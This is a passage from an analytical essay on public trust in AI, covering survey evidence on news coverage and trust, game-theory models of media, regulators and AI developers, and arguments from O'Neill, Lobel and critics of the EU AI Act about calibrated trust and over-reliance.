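The political pattern isn't stable, either. In Brewer and colleagues' panel, strong Republicans moved about 0.24 points further against AI than strong Democrats over six months in 2020. By 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. The questions differed, so this may not be a true reversal, but a newspaper that wanted to reassure sceptical readers would have aimed at different people in 2020 and 2026.

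### When the news turned darker

If tone drives trust, trust should fall when the news gets worse. The British government's tracker allows a rough check, though it covers news about data and trust in the organisations that hold data, not AI.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote in its first report that people's hopes and fears about data were "reflected in, and influenced by, media stories". There is good evidence that the stories reflected people's attitudes. People who remembered a negative story mostly recalled social media companies selling personal data, or leaks, and data security was the risk that worried the public most. The claim that the stories influenced attitudes is a guess, because nobody compared people who had seen the stories with people who hadn't. The Centre also collected six months of news stories to compare with the survey, but left out stories about Covid-19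 data because there were too many. Most of the positive stories people remembered were about Covid, so the collection was bound to look more negative than the news had been.

By the fourth round, DSIT had softened the claim and called media stories a factor that "may be" important. It also had four years of figures:

| | Late 2021 | Summer 2022 | August 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a recent news story about data | 37% | 40% | 48% | 44% |
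| Of those, called the story mainly negative | 37% | 53% | 65% | 56% |
| Of those, called it mainly positive | 25% | 15% | 12% | 19% |
| Trusted the NHS to act in their best interest | 89% | 89% | 85% | 85% |

The share of remembered stories that were negative rose by 28 points in under two years. Over the same period, trust in the NHS fell by 4 points and trust in academic researchers didn't change. Trust in social media companies, which featured in many of the negative stories, was 36 per cent at the start and 33 per cent at the end. Trust in the government rose from 31 to 38 per cent as the remembered news became less negative after 2023. But the last round took place just after a general election, which is a simpler explanation for the rise.

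These figures depend on people's memory of the news, which is poor. In 2024, 52 per cent of the people who said they had come across a story about data couldn't say what it was about. A forgotten story might still have left an impression, but this survey can't detect it.

The tracker offers a clue about whether people who read about a fine for a data leak remember the leak or the fine. Northern Ireland's police service suffered a serious data breach in August 2023. In May 2024 the UK's data protection regulator announced a £750,000 fine for it, which put the case back in the news a couple of months before the survey. When DSIT asked people what they remembered, those in Northern Ireland were the most likely in the UK to mention data breaches or leaks. They seem to have remembered the leak rather than the fine, which weakens the idea that visible enforcement builds trust. But DSIT had sorted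 the answers into broad themes, so an answer like "the police were fined for losing data" may well have been counted under leaks.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between coverage of AI and how people feel about it. It was written for CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to organisations that want to manage their reputations. The report covers the first half of 2026 and draws on CARMA's evaluation of 6,006 articles from 500 large outlets in 45 markets and its survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. It ends with eight pieces of advice for public relations staff, such as making transparency a "competitive advantage", and the company's contact details.

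Coverage got worse by every measure. Positive articles fell from 57 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent, and negative ones rose from 13 to 28 per cent. CARMA also sorts coverage by the emotion it conveys, and the share that conveyed trust dropped from 35 to 26 per cent. Yet the share of the *public* who chose trust as their strongest feeling about AI went up, from 28 to 33 per cent. (The report's summary gives the rise as 26 to 30 per cent. The higher figures leave out people who felt none of the emotions on offer, which would account for the difference.)

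Taken at face value, this is evidence that people don't simply adopt the tone of the news. Sanchis suggests that headlines shape people's feelings about AI, but that everyday use increasingly does too. The survey answers on military AI also fit this view. More than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with autonomous weapons, although coverage of these weapons was overwhelmingly negative.

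But CARMA measured trust differently from other surveys. It asked people to pick the one emotion they felt most strongly from a list that also included excitement, fear and concern, anger and indifference. Someone who trusted AI in 2025 but was even more excited by it would have been counted under excitement. Once her excitement faded, she would be counted under trust, even if she trusted AI no more than before. Excitement fell between the two rounds, so this may explain at least some of the rise in trust. The articles also came from many more countries than the survey respondents did, and the report doesn't explain how CARMA decides that an article conveys trust.

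The report also draws a conclusion that its own figures undermine. Its summary says that stories presenting AI as a reliable partner became more prominent as public trust rose, and that messages about responsible AI are therefore "beginning to resonate". But it later says that the trust conveyed by the media fell while the public's rose. The company behind the report advises clients on their messages, so only the first claim helps its business.

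It found that chief executives and other senior managers made up more than half of the people quoted about AI, and that articles quoting chief executives were the most positive. Chief executives were also among the people trusted least on the subject, while academics, who were more measured, were trusted most. Readers may discount good news about AI when it comes mainly from the people selling it, which may help explain why positive coverage has so little effect.

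### What nobody has tested

None of the experimenters showed people coverage on more than one occasion or followed up with them a week later. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues named repeated exposure and lasting effects as gaps in the research, and the later experiments described here fill neither.

Without knowing how fast the effect of an article fades, we can't tell whether a laboratory result implies a trivial influence over a year or a huge one. Suppose that one worrying article lowers trust by 0.1 standard deviations, and that a person reads one such article a week. If half of the effect wears off each week, her trust settles at 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 0.2 standard deviations below where it started. If only a tenth wears off each week, it settles a full standard deviation lower, which would be an enormous change in public opinion. Both calculations assume that the twentieth article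 lowers trust as much as the first, which is probably wrong.

Participants in these experiments also can't choose what they read. At home, people who dislike AI can pick an outlet that agrees with them, and people who are bored by it can skip the subject. Coverage might therefore affect trust less than experiments suggest, since alarming stories mostly reach people who are already alarmed. It might equally have more effect, if years of one-sided reading harden a mild opinion. Researchers could find out by buying a random group of people a six-month subscription to a particular newsletter and measuring their trust before, during and some time after.

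The one-sentence and mock-article experiments measured support for AI or views about its likely effects, and neither is the same as trust. Far more people accept AI than trust it, so an article could easily change one without changing the other. Of the experiments covered here, only the two by Silva Luna and colleagues link the tone of an article to trust in an AI system. Both took place in Germany, and the only one that found a direct effect was about a medical chatbot.

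No one has tested balanced coverage in the sense of coverage that matches the evidence, either. The closest attempts are the pair of opposing sentences and the Dutch article that played down the threats, but the researchers didn't base the mix on the evidence in either case. A proper test would need at least two AI systems, one that works well and one that doesn't, and an accurate article about each. Trust should rise among readers of the first article and fall among readers of the second. Average trust across the two groups, the usual measure, might not change, so the experiment would look like a failure.

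## When would a regulator or a free press make trust deserved?

Accurate news could help people tell a good AI system from a bad one. It could also lead companies to make their systems safer, if they expect reporters to expose unsafe ones and customers to leave. The threat of a fine could have the same effect. If so, the law or the press would make AI more trustworthy, and any extra trust would be deserved. Researchers can't easily experiment on whole markets, so they have studied this possibility with mathematical models.

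### Strategies that spread

The models come from evolutionary game theory, which began as a way of explaining animal behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the "evolution" in it need not be biological and can mean changes in people's beliefs and norms. A modeller lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff for every combination. Strategies that pay better than average then become more common:

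change in a strategy's share = its current share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Players in such a model don't have to plan ahead; they only need to copy others who are doing better. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out that even copying requires people to know which strategies others are using and which of them work better. Someone choosing a mole-checking app rarely knows whether her neighbour's careful research led to a better one.

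Evidence that people copy success is mixed. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people in Brussels play 50 rounds of a game in which each player earns more by exploiting the others, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Some players could see how much their neighbours earned, and they copied more successful neighbours, especially when the gap in earnings was large. But cooperation fell to about 30 per cent whether or not players could see the earnings, below the 45 to 60 per cent that theory had suggested.

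The models are therefore most useful for checking whether safe products would follow from a given set of incentives, and which incentive matters most. They can't show how much a real law or newspaper would achieve, because the researchers choose the payoffs instead of measuring them. Most of the models also treat adopting an AI product as trusting it, though adoption is closer to reliance. And they assume that users can refuse the product, so they fit the mole app better than software that ranks job applicants.

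### Accurate media and media that guess

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled a market with no regulator. Companies, which they call creators, make either safe or unsafe AI products. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of media. Accurate media investigate creators, and their readers pay for this. Free media don't investigate and in effect toss a coin. Six quantities determine the payoffs:

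- **b_u:** what a user gains from adopting a safe product
- **c_u:** what a user loses by adopting an unsafe one
- **b_c:** what a creator earns when a user adopts its product
- **c_c:** the extra cost of making the product safe
- **c_i:** what a user pays for accurate media
- **q:** the chance that accurate media judge a creator correctly

| User's strategy | User's payoff if the product is safe | Creator's payoff if safe | User's payoff if unsafe | Creator's payoff if unsafe |
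|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b_u | b_c − c_c | −c_u | b_c |
| Never adopt | 0 | −c_c | 0 | 0 |
| Follow free media | 0.5b_u | 0.5b_c − c_c | −0.5c_u | 0.5b_c |
| Follow accurate media | qb_u − c_i | qb_c − c_c | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i | (1 − q)b_c |

Suppose a share *y* of creators is safe. A user who adopts without any information gains b_u with probability *y* and loses c_u otherwise, so adopting pays only if

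*y*b_u − (1 − *y*)c_u > 0, which simplifies to *y* > c_u/(b_u + c_u).

With invented values of b_u = 4 and c_u = 6, the threshold is 6/10, so blind adoption leaves users better off on average only if more than 60 per cent of creators are safe. The more harm an unsafe product does, the higher the threshold.

For a creator, the question is whether users treat it differently when its product is safe. Those who always adopt, never adopt or follow free media don't. Only readers of accurate media do, because they adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If all users follow accurate media, safety pays when

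qb_c − c_c > (1 − q)b_c, which simplifies to (2q − 1)b_c > c_c.

Suppose b_c is 4 and c_c is 1. If the media are right 90 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, well above c_c, so creators do better by being safe. If the media are right 60 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below c_c, so creators do better by cutting corners. Safety is the better choice only when the media are right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

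If only some users read accurate media, the left side shrinks in proportion. In this example, about 31 per cent of users (1/3.2) must follow such media before safety is worthwhile. That is demanding because they must also act on what they read, and many people can't recall what a news story was about.

Users will pay for accurate media only if the market contains enough of both kinds of creator. With the same numbers and a price of c_i = 0.5, the payoffs give these best choices:

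| Share of creators that are safe | Best choice for a user |
|---|---|
| Below 26% | Never adopt |
| 26% to 84% | Pay for accurate media |
| Above 84% | Adopt without checking |

This is why the market in the model doesn't settle. When many users follow accurate media, creators make safe products. Users then stop paying for news they no longer seem to need, and unsafe creators return to exploit them. If enough users still follow accurate media, the cycle starts again. If too few creators are safe, users stop adopting AI, and creators have no reason to pay for safety.

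Which of these happens can depend on the starting point. In one example, a market that began with 50 per cent safe creators kept cycling, while one that began with 45 per cent collapsed. Of the 1,172,286 starting points the researchers tried, 38.6 per cent ended with no adoption and only unsafe products. In a version with small populations, where players sometimes tried a new strategy at random, the market could recover even from that state.

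### Accuracy and tone

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues left slanted coverage for later work, but their payoffs can be extended to include it. A creator's incentive to make its product safe depends on how much more often users adopt it when it is safe than when it is unsafe. The creator does better by making it safe if that difference in adoption rates, multiplied by b_c, exceeds c_c. The next table uses the same numbers as before and assumes that all users follow the coverage described.

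| Coverage | Recommends a safe product | Recommends an unsafe product | Creator's gain from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favourable | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| Always hostile | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| Half favourable, half hostile, at random | 50% | 50% | −1 |
| Accurate nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | +2.2 |
| Leans hostile but well informed | 60% | 5% | +1.2 |

Coverage that is always favourable or always hostile gives creators no reason to be safe. The free media are balanced in the sense of running equal numbers of good and bad stories, but they don't give creators a reason either. The newspaper that leans hostile puts people off four safe products in ten, which is a real loss to readers, but it still makes safety worthwhile for creators.

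How favourable accurate coverage is depends on how many AI creators are safe. If 80 per cent are safe, media that are right 90 per cent of the time will judge 74 per cent of creators favourably. If 20 per cent are safe, the figure is 26 per cent. To move either figure towards half, an editor would have to misreport some products.

The researchers suggest modelling bias as an outlet's opinion of all creators before it investigates, which it drops only if it discovers the truth. If an outlet discovers the truth 70 per cent of the time, an optimistic one recommends every safe product and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, while a pessimistic one recommends 70 per cent of safe products and no unsafe ones. Both are 70 points more likely to recommend a safe product than an unsafe one, so the bias doesn't change creators' incentive to make safe products. It does affect readers, who buy more unsafe products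 if the outlet is optimistic and miss more safe ones if it is pessimistic.

Likewise, an article warning that AI in general is dangerous, or promising that it will cure diseases, affects the sales of safe and unsafe products alike. To reward safety, reporters have to name products and say which ones failed.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give examples of this kind of pressure. In 2024, users spread word that Google's AI search answers had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, news outlets picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. In 2019, the *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to Siri recordings, some of them highly private. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in before it reviewed their recordings. The GDPR had already been in effect for more than a year, but this change came only after the newspaper's report. These examples show that such pressure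 can change what companies do, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and stories that companies ignored are harder to notice.

### What keeps a regulator honest

A regulator can make up for inattentive users by fining unsafe creators whether or not anyone reads the news, but only if it does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as players with interests of their own, who can either enforce the rules, which costs money, or cut corners. They receive funding when people adopt AI, for example from taxes on sales.

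In the basic version, regulators always become lax, because a diligent regulator receives the same funding as a lax one but also pays for inspections. The size of the fine makes no difference, because nobody imposes it. Creators then make unsafe products, which everyone adopts if they are still slightly useful and nobody adopts if they are harmful.

In one of two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe creators. This works for a while, but once creators behave safely, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop looking and unsafe products return. In some simulations this cycle continued indefinitely while every user kept adopting AI.

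The other remedy was to have users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. Suppose that all users do this and all creators are safe. A diligent regulator then earns its funding minus the cost of enforcement, and a lax one earns nothing. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a diligent regulator earns 3.5, and safe products, real enforcement and wide adoption sustain one another. With a cost of 5, a diligent regulator loses money and the arrangement cannot last.

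Regulation therefore fails in this model under any of these conditions:

- **Users can't tell a good regulator from a bad one.** Their trust then rewards both equally.
- **Enforcement costs more than the funding that adoption brings in.** The researchers think this is plausible for the most advanced AI, because regulators need costly computing power and experts whom the companies also want to hire.
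- **The fine is smaller than the cost of safety.** A creator then prefers to pay it, which is Sutcliffe's complaint about large companies.

Users who trust only good regulators can also end up worse off. If enforcement is too expensive and unsafe AI is still slightly useful, they refuse products that would have helped them a little.

The model's remedy depends on the public judging how well regulators enforce AI law. Most people in the 47-country survey didn't know of any AI law in their country, so few of them could be doing this. The remedy also depends on how regulators are funded. A regulator with a fixed government budget loses no money when users refuse to adopt AI. A regulator whose funding depends on adoption has a reason to appear diligent, which may be easier than being diligent. The model rules this out by assuming that the regulator's reputation is accurate.

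### Reporting on the regulator

Users need someone to tell them which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to journalists and other commentators, who also have their own interests. They gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. They can pay to investigate, which makes them right every time, or they can guess.

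Investigating pays for a commentator only if

share of users who follow commentators × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose commentators who guess are wrong half the time, and the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong are both 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, it is worthwhile for commentators only if more than half of all users follow them. If it costs 5, the reward and penalty must add up to more than 10, even if every user follows them. Careful reporting is also less likely when readers quickly forget an outlet's mistakes.

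Balabanova and colleagues compared two jobs for commentators. One is reporting on creators. When commentators do this honestly, users follow them, creators make safe products, and regulators stop enforcing because they have nothing left to do. The researchers present this as a way to manage without strict regulation. It seems fragile, though, because regulators may not start enforcing again if the press later stops investigating. With the values from one of the researchers' examples, if every creator were unsafe and every commentator were guessing, a regulator would gain at most 0.25 from enforcing the rules, at a cost of 0.5.

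When commentators report on regulators instead, the regulators keep doing their job. Trust, safety and enforcement then all persist in most of the cases the team tried. The main exception is when regulation is very expensive. On this model, the most useful stories about the Medicare breach may have been the later ones, about the government's delay.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) kept the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues but replaced the equations with copies of a language model playing the user, the creator and the regulator. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

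The results depended on the model. In single games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's record made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more law-abiding, but led Mistral Large's players to stop trusting, stop making safe products and stop enforcing the rules. When the same players met for ten rounds, GPT-4o's users trusted little and Mistral Large's players mostly cooperated.

The payoffs hardly explain why Mistral Large's users refused in the single games. A user who followed the regulator's record could gain 4 and lose at most 0.4, while one who refused earned nothing. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed real people's low opinion of regulators from their training data. If so, a language model's answers might reflect public attitudes, but two models that give opposite answers can't both be good stand-ins for the public. Balabanova and colleagues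 ran a similar test with commentators added. Their simulated regulators mostly failed to enforce the rules even when commentators were reporting on them, contrary to what the equations predicted.

### Trust as checking less often

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, object that earlier models treat trusting an AI system and adopting it as the same thing. In their model, users deal with the same creator repeatedly, and trust means checking the creator less often. Some users check every time and leave as soon as they find an unsafe product. Others check until the creator has behaved well for several rounds, then check only occasionally. Some always adopt and never check.

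The researchers find three long-run outcomes: nobody adopts and products are unsafe, everybody adopts unsafe products, or everybody adopts safe ones. The last is stable only if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the cost of making it safe. Even then, if unsafe products are harmful, adoption can stay at zero, because creators earn nothing by making products safer when nobody uses them.

Even when a fine is too small to deter unsafe creators, a small share of users who check can make safety more profitable. In one of the examples, a creator earns 4 each time a user adopts, safety costs 0.5 and the fine is 0.1. Over ten rounds with a user who never checks, an unsafe creator earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. A user who checks leaves an unsafe creator after the first round, which cuts that creator's average to 0.39. If everyone else adopts without checking, safety is more profitable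 once about 11 per cent of users check.

That 11 per cent rate of checking is hard to sustain, because checking takes time or money and, once most products are safe, each user does better by leaving it to someone else. In the simulations, when checks cost little, creators made safe products even with the small fine. When each check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a user gained from a safe product, the market cycled between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, creators made unsafe products, and adoption collapsed.

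Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend raising penalties and making AI systems easier to check through public audits, standard documentation and independent tests. This fits Knowles and Richards's proposal that auditors read the documents on the public's behalf, since one audit can replace thousands of private checks.

The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because The Anh Han of Teesside University belonged to all five teams behind them. The model of checking also leaves out the obvious danger that a company will behave well until its users stop checking and then cut corners, because each creator in the model is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round.

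## Is more trust in AI the right aim?

Some critics think governments should aim to make AI systems, and the organisations behind them, trustworthy, rather than try to raise trust in AI. People would then be left to decide whom to trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument about doctors, teachers and politicians two decades before ChatGPT. The main reply is that people don't benefit from a good system if they refuse to use it.

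### Trust in whom, and for what?

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects three common opinions: that trust has declined, that people should have more of it, and that somebody should rebuild it. She doubts the decline because pollsters ask about whole groups, while most people trust only some members of a group, and only for some things. She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. She calls more trust a "stupid aim" because it matters who is trusted. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much.

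O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from everyone else. That means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. The mole app is competent if it can tell a cancer from a freckle, and reliable if it still can after the next software update. Its maker is honest if it tells users the truth about the error rate and what happens to their photos. Of these requirements, privacy law deals only with honesty about the photos.

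O'Neill points out that a company can't rebuild trust by itself, because other people give it. The company can only give them good reasons to. She trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because it has made itself vulnerable to her. The mole app's maker might similarly promise to pay compensation whenever the app misses a cancer. That promise would cost a careless company far more than a careful one, so it is better evidence of care than a friendly privacy notice.

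Organisations that deserve trust may still not get it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) notes that when Britain began requiring annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists. It adds that people whose group has suffered discrimination can have good reason to doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else. This is a drawback of O'Neill's approach, but an advertising campaign that raised trust in a good laboratory would work just as well for a bad one.

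### Accountability and the press

Governments usually try to make institutions trustworthy by inspecting them, and O'Neill (2002) thinks they often do it badly. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures, she says that targets and league tables had distorted the work of British hospitals and schools. A hospital ordered to shorten its waiting list has a reason to do whichever operations shorten it fastest. A school can improve its ranking by choosing an easier exam. Governments promised accountability to the public, but in practice staff answered to regulators and funders.

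She also notes that reported mistrust grew during these reforms. This is weak evidence, since she argues in the same lectures that polls reveal little about whom people really trust. She uses it mainly to hold the reformers to their own standard.

Her alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. She doubts that standardised reporting helps, whereas Knowles and Richards want developers to document every AI system in a standard form. They do agree with her that experts should be the ones reading the reports. She doesn't think that publishing more information helps much either, because people may write blander reports if they know the reports will become public. In her view, deception is the main threat to trust, and an organisation can deceive people while publishing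 a great deal.

O'Neill applies the same test to journalists, who demand accountability from others. In *Conceptions of Press Freedom in a Globalising World* (2008), she says reporting should be accurate and "assessable", meaning that it gives readers enough context and evidence to judge the claims for themselves. She wants newspapers to correct mistakes prominently and to disclose what they pay for stories and the financial interests of their owners and reporters. If they won't do this voluntarily, she thinks the state could regulate how they work, but not what they print.

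This standard differs from balance. A glowing article about the mole app would pass if it said who paid for the trial and how many cancers the app missed. An article quoting one enthusiast and one sceptic could fail, because readers couldn't tell which of them knew the subject. But a government with power over newsroom procedures could use it against newspapers it dislikes, and the paper says little about how to prevent that.

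### Too much trust

Over-reliance means acting on an AI system's output more than its performance warrants. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Skipping the check is sometimes sensible, for example when AI drafts a reminder about the office party. But the 56 per cent includes only people who noticed and admitted their mistakes.

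People may also be poor judges of their own skill. About half of all respondents didn't feel they understood AI, yet three in five said they could use it effectively, so at least one in ten said both.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice harming one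 group and how much from good advice helping the other.

Researchers usually propose calibrated trust as the remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a family doctor judges 85 in 100 moles correctly, whatever the patient's skin colour. The mole app judges 95 in 100 correctly on pale skin and 70 in 100 on dark skin, and four in five of the clinic's patients have pale skin.

| Who follows the app instead of the doctor | Correct, pale skin | Correct, dark skin | Correct, all patients |
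|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Everybody | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Only patients with pale skin | 95% | 85% | 93% |

A campaign that persuaded everybody to trust the app would improve the clinic's average but make things much worse for patients with dark skin. If half the clinic's patients had dark skin, the average would also fall, from 85 to 82.5 per cent. Yet a poll would show the most trust in the second row, and a government that measured its success by the poll would prefer that row to the third.

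Patients can reach the third row only if somebody tells them where the app fails. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, reports that people who are familiar with an automated system and understand it judge its competence more accurately. That is plausible for a tool people use every day and can check, but familiarity helps less when an app assesses a mole, because the patient may not learn for years that it was wrong.

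### Too little trust

The first row of the table also shows a failure. If nobody follows the app, the clinic misjudges eight more moles in every 100 than it needs to. Engineers call this disuse, and *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* notes that experiments have shown trust plays a major part in both disuse and misuse.

The law professor Orly Lobel takes the problem of too little trust more seriously than most legal scholars do. In her 2023 post *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, she describes two opposite errors, "algorithmic aversion" and "algorithmic adoration", and wants regulators to correct both. As evidence of aversion, she cites studies in which people avoided an algorithm even after watching it outperform a person. She also cites an experiment in which doctors received chest X-rays with advice on the diagnosis. Humans had written all the advice, but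 radiologists rated it lower when the researchers labelled it as coming from AI.

Lobel worries that laws requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, such as one Quebec passed in 2021 and the transparency rules in the draft AI Act, may put people off systems that would have served them well. The abstract of her article *The Law of AI for Good*, which appears in barnoldlaw's *AI, Regulation and Trust* (2023), also criticizes privacy law because limits on data collection can make AI less accurate and less fair. She proposes a right to an automated decision alongside the right to a human one, and asks lawmakers to compare AI with the people it would replace instead of with perfection.

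It is fair to ask for that comparison, and the clinic shows why. But the X-ray experiment supports her less than it seems to. *Do as AI say* (2021) also found that inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried, even though the radiologists said they thought less of the AI's advice. This is a reason not to treat what people say about AI as a guide to how they use it.

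It's also unclear what should replace the disclosure rules. A patient with dark skin needs to know that an app is assessing her mole, because the app does worse than the doctor on dark skin. If a company hid the AI to avoid putting people off, it would gain trust through the kind of deception that O'Neill objects to. Lobel doesn't recommend hiding it. She wants governments to teach people when AI deserves their trust, though the Pakistani trial suggests that this will be slow.

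More trust might not bring in many new users, because the main reasons non-users give are that they aren't interested in AI or don't need it.

### Acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act is an attempt to make AI trustworthy by law. Laux and colleagues studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and concluded that it confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems with "unacceptable" risks. A high-risk system could go on sale if its remaining risks were "acceptable" and it had passed a check called a conformity assessment. The final Act kept this structure.

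Laux and colleagues object that developers of many high-risk systems can carry out the check themselves, even though they want to sell the product. They also object that the proposal left decisions about acceptable risk mostly to technical experts, although these decisions are partly moral. Suppose experts accept the mole app because it beats doctors on average. Their judgement could be reasonable for the health service as a whole and still give a woman with dark skin no reason to trust the app.

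They also argue that an organisation has to keep earning trustworthiness after a system goes on sale, through repeated checks, communication and accountability. This criticism is slightly unfair to the Act, which requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. But the label "trustworthy" does encourage people to think the matter is settled.

The Commission's plan also has a problem with cause and effect. Earlier research found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk acceptable, but it didn't establish which comes first. If trust in institutions comes first, Laux and colleagues point out, people must already trust the AI Act before it can make them trust AI. If acceptance comes first, people's experience of AI will matter more than the Act. Their analysis covers only AI in public bodies, where a wrong judgement by an expert does the most damage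 because citizens often can't refuse the service.

The Act's defenders could answer that people need shortcuts. High-risk AI systems must carry the CE (*conformité européenne*) mark, which toys and some other products also need to be sold in the EU. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a stand-in for trustworthiness that lets specialists do the checking on everybody's behalf. Few patients could test a diagnostic system themselves, just as few parents test a toy for lead paint. But the mark is only as reliable as its supervision, and it shows only whether a system meets the requirements, when a patient would need to know how well it works for someone like her. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports another criticism, that the Act's focus on risk neglects the relationships between patients, doctors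 and regulators on which trust in healthcare depends.

### "Trustworthy AI" as a slogan

In *The trustification of AI* (2024), the political scientist Jascha Bareis finds no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's framework for AI, and suspects that the vagueness is useful to politicians. The phrase "trustworthy AI" works as an "empty signifier", a term with so little fixed meaning that everybody can support it. Companies can take it to mean that the software won't break down, and ethicists that AI will respect people's rights. The Commission could then present a conflict between them as a consensus.

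The slogan also hides trade-offs. Developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to explain or less discriminatory, and strong privacy rules conflict with business models that depend on personal data. Users face trade-offs too. Bareis cites a German study in which people valued AI assistants that could explain themselves, but hardly enough to make up for a price of €1.99 a month.

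Lobbying is the other half of the argument. Bareis reports that technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, and that industry had 86 per cent of the European Commission's closed-door meetings on the AI Act in 2023 (though the article's count, 73 of 98, is 74 per cent). Meetings don't prove influence, but Bareis also says that industry succeeded in reducing the European Parliament's proposed checks on general-purpose models, which would have covered fundamental rights, to transparency rules. If voters come to think that "trustworthy AI" was a cover for this lobbying, the slogan will have reduced trust overall.

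The AI Act can be clear even if its slogan about trust is vague. Its duties on testing and documentation can protect people without defining trust. Bareis's most practical proposal is that politicians should say openly what the downsides of each rule are and who wanted it. They would then also no longer have to present every compromise as a good one.

### What law can reach

Even a well-made law can influence only some of what makes people trust AI. In *Regulating for trust*, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) drew on older research into trust in automation to identify 16 factors that affect trust, and asked how much regulation could influence each. They think regulation has a better chance of influencing trust when it controls the types of task that AI may perform. They expect less from measures that make people aware of complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept a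 machine's suggestions too readily).

The difference makes sense given what an inspector can check. She can find out whether a hospital lets software diagnose patients without a doctor. She can also confirm that a nurse attended a course on automation bias, but not whether the nurse stopped to think before accepting the software's score.

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. The Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a regulatory law, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Technical, psychological and social causes of the bias interact, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to eliminate it. Bareis cites a 2022 study in which human supervision failed to correct people's overconfidence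 in faulty algorithms.

This suggests a way round the problem of calibration. A regulator could ban the use of the mole app on dark skin until it performs as well as a doctor there. The clinic would get the results in the table's third row, and patients wouldn't need to know about error rates. But the ban could leave people with dark skin who can't see a doctor worse off, because an app that is right 70 per cent of the time may be better than nothing.

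### The uses of distrust

If people should trust an AI system only as far as it deserves, distrust is sometimes the right response, and it can also lead to better rules. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer studied how regulation emerged for AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkouts. They found that distrust goes together with politicisation, which commonly leads to regulation, and that distrust probably helped to cause the politicisation of AI in the EU. A campaign that had reassured Europeans in 2019 might have removed some of the pressure for the AI Act. Bareis likewise calls distrust a "healthy watchdog mechanism", because people who distrust an AI system or its regulator are the ones who report problems.

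Distrust can produce bad rules in the same way, as the Tony Blair Institute would say it did with genetically modified crops. Much depends on whether the regulator can tell a justified complaint from a panic, and on whether people believe it can. Ford (2026), a law professor writing about finance, thinks regulators should treat their own trustworthiness as a goal, alongside aims such as financial stability and consumer protection. She wants them to show honesty, competence and reliability in ways that convince ordinary people as well as bankers. AI regulators have even more need to do this, because most of them are new and unknown to the public.

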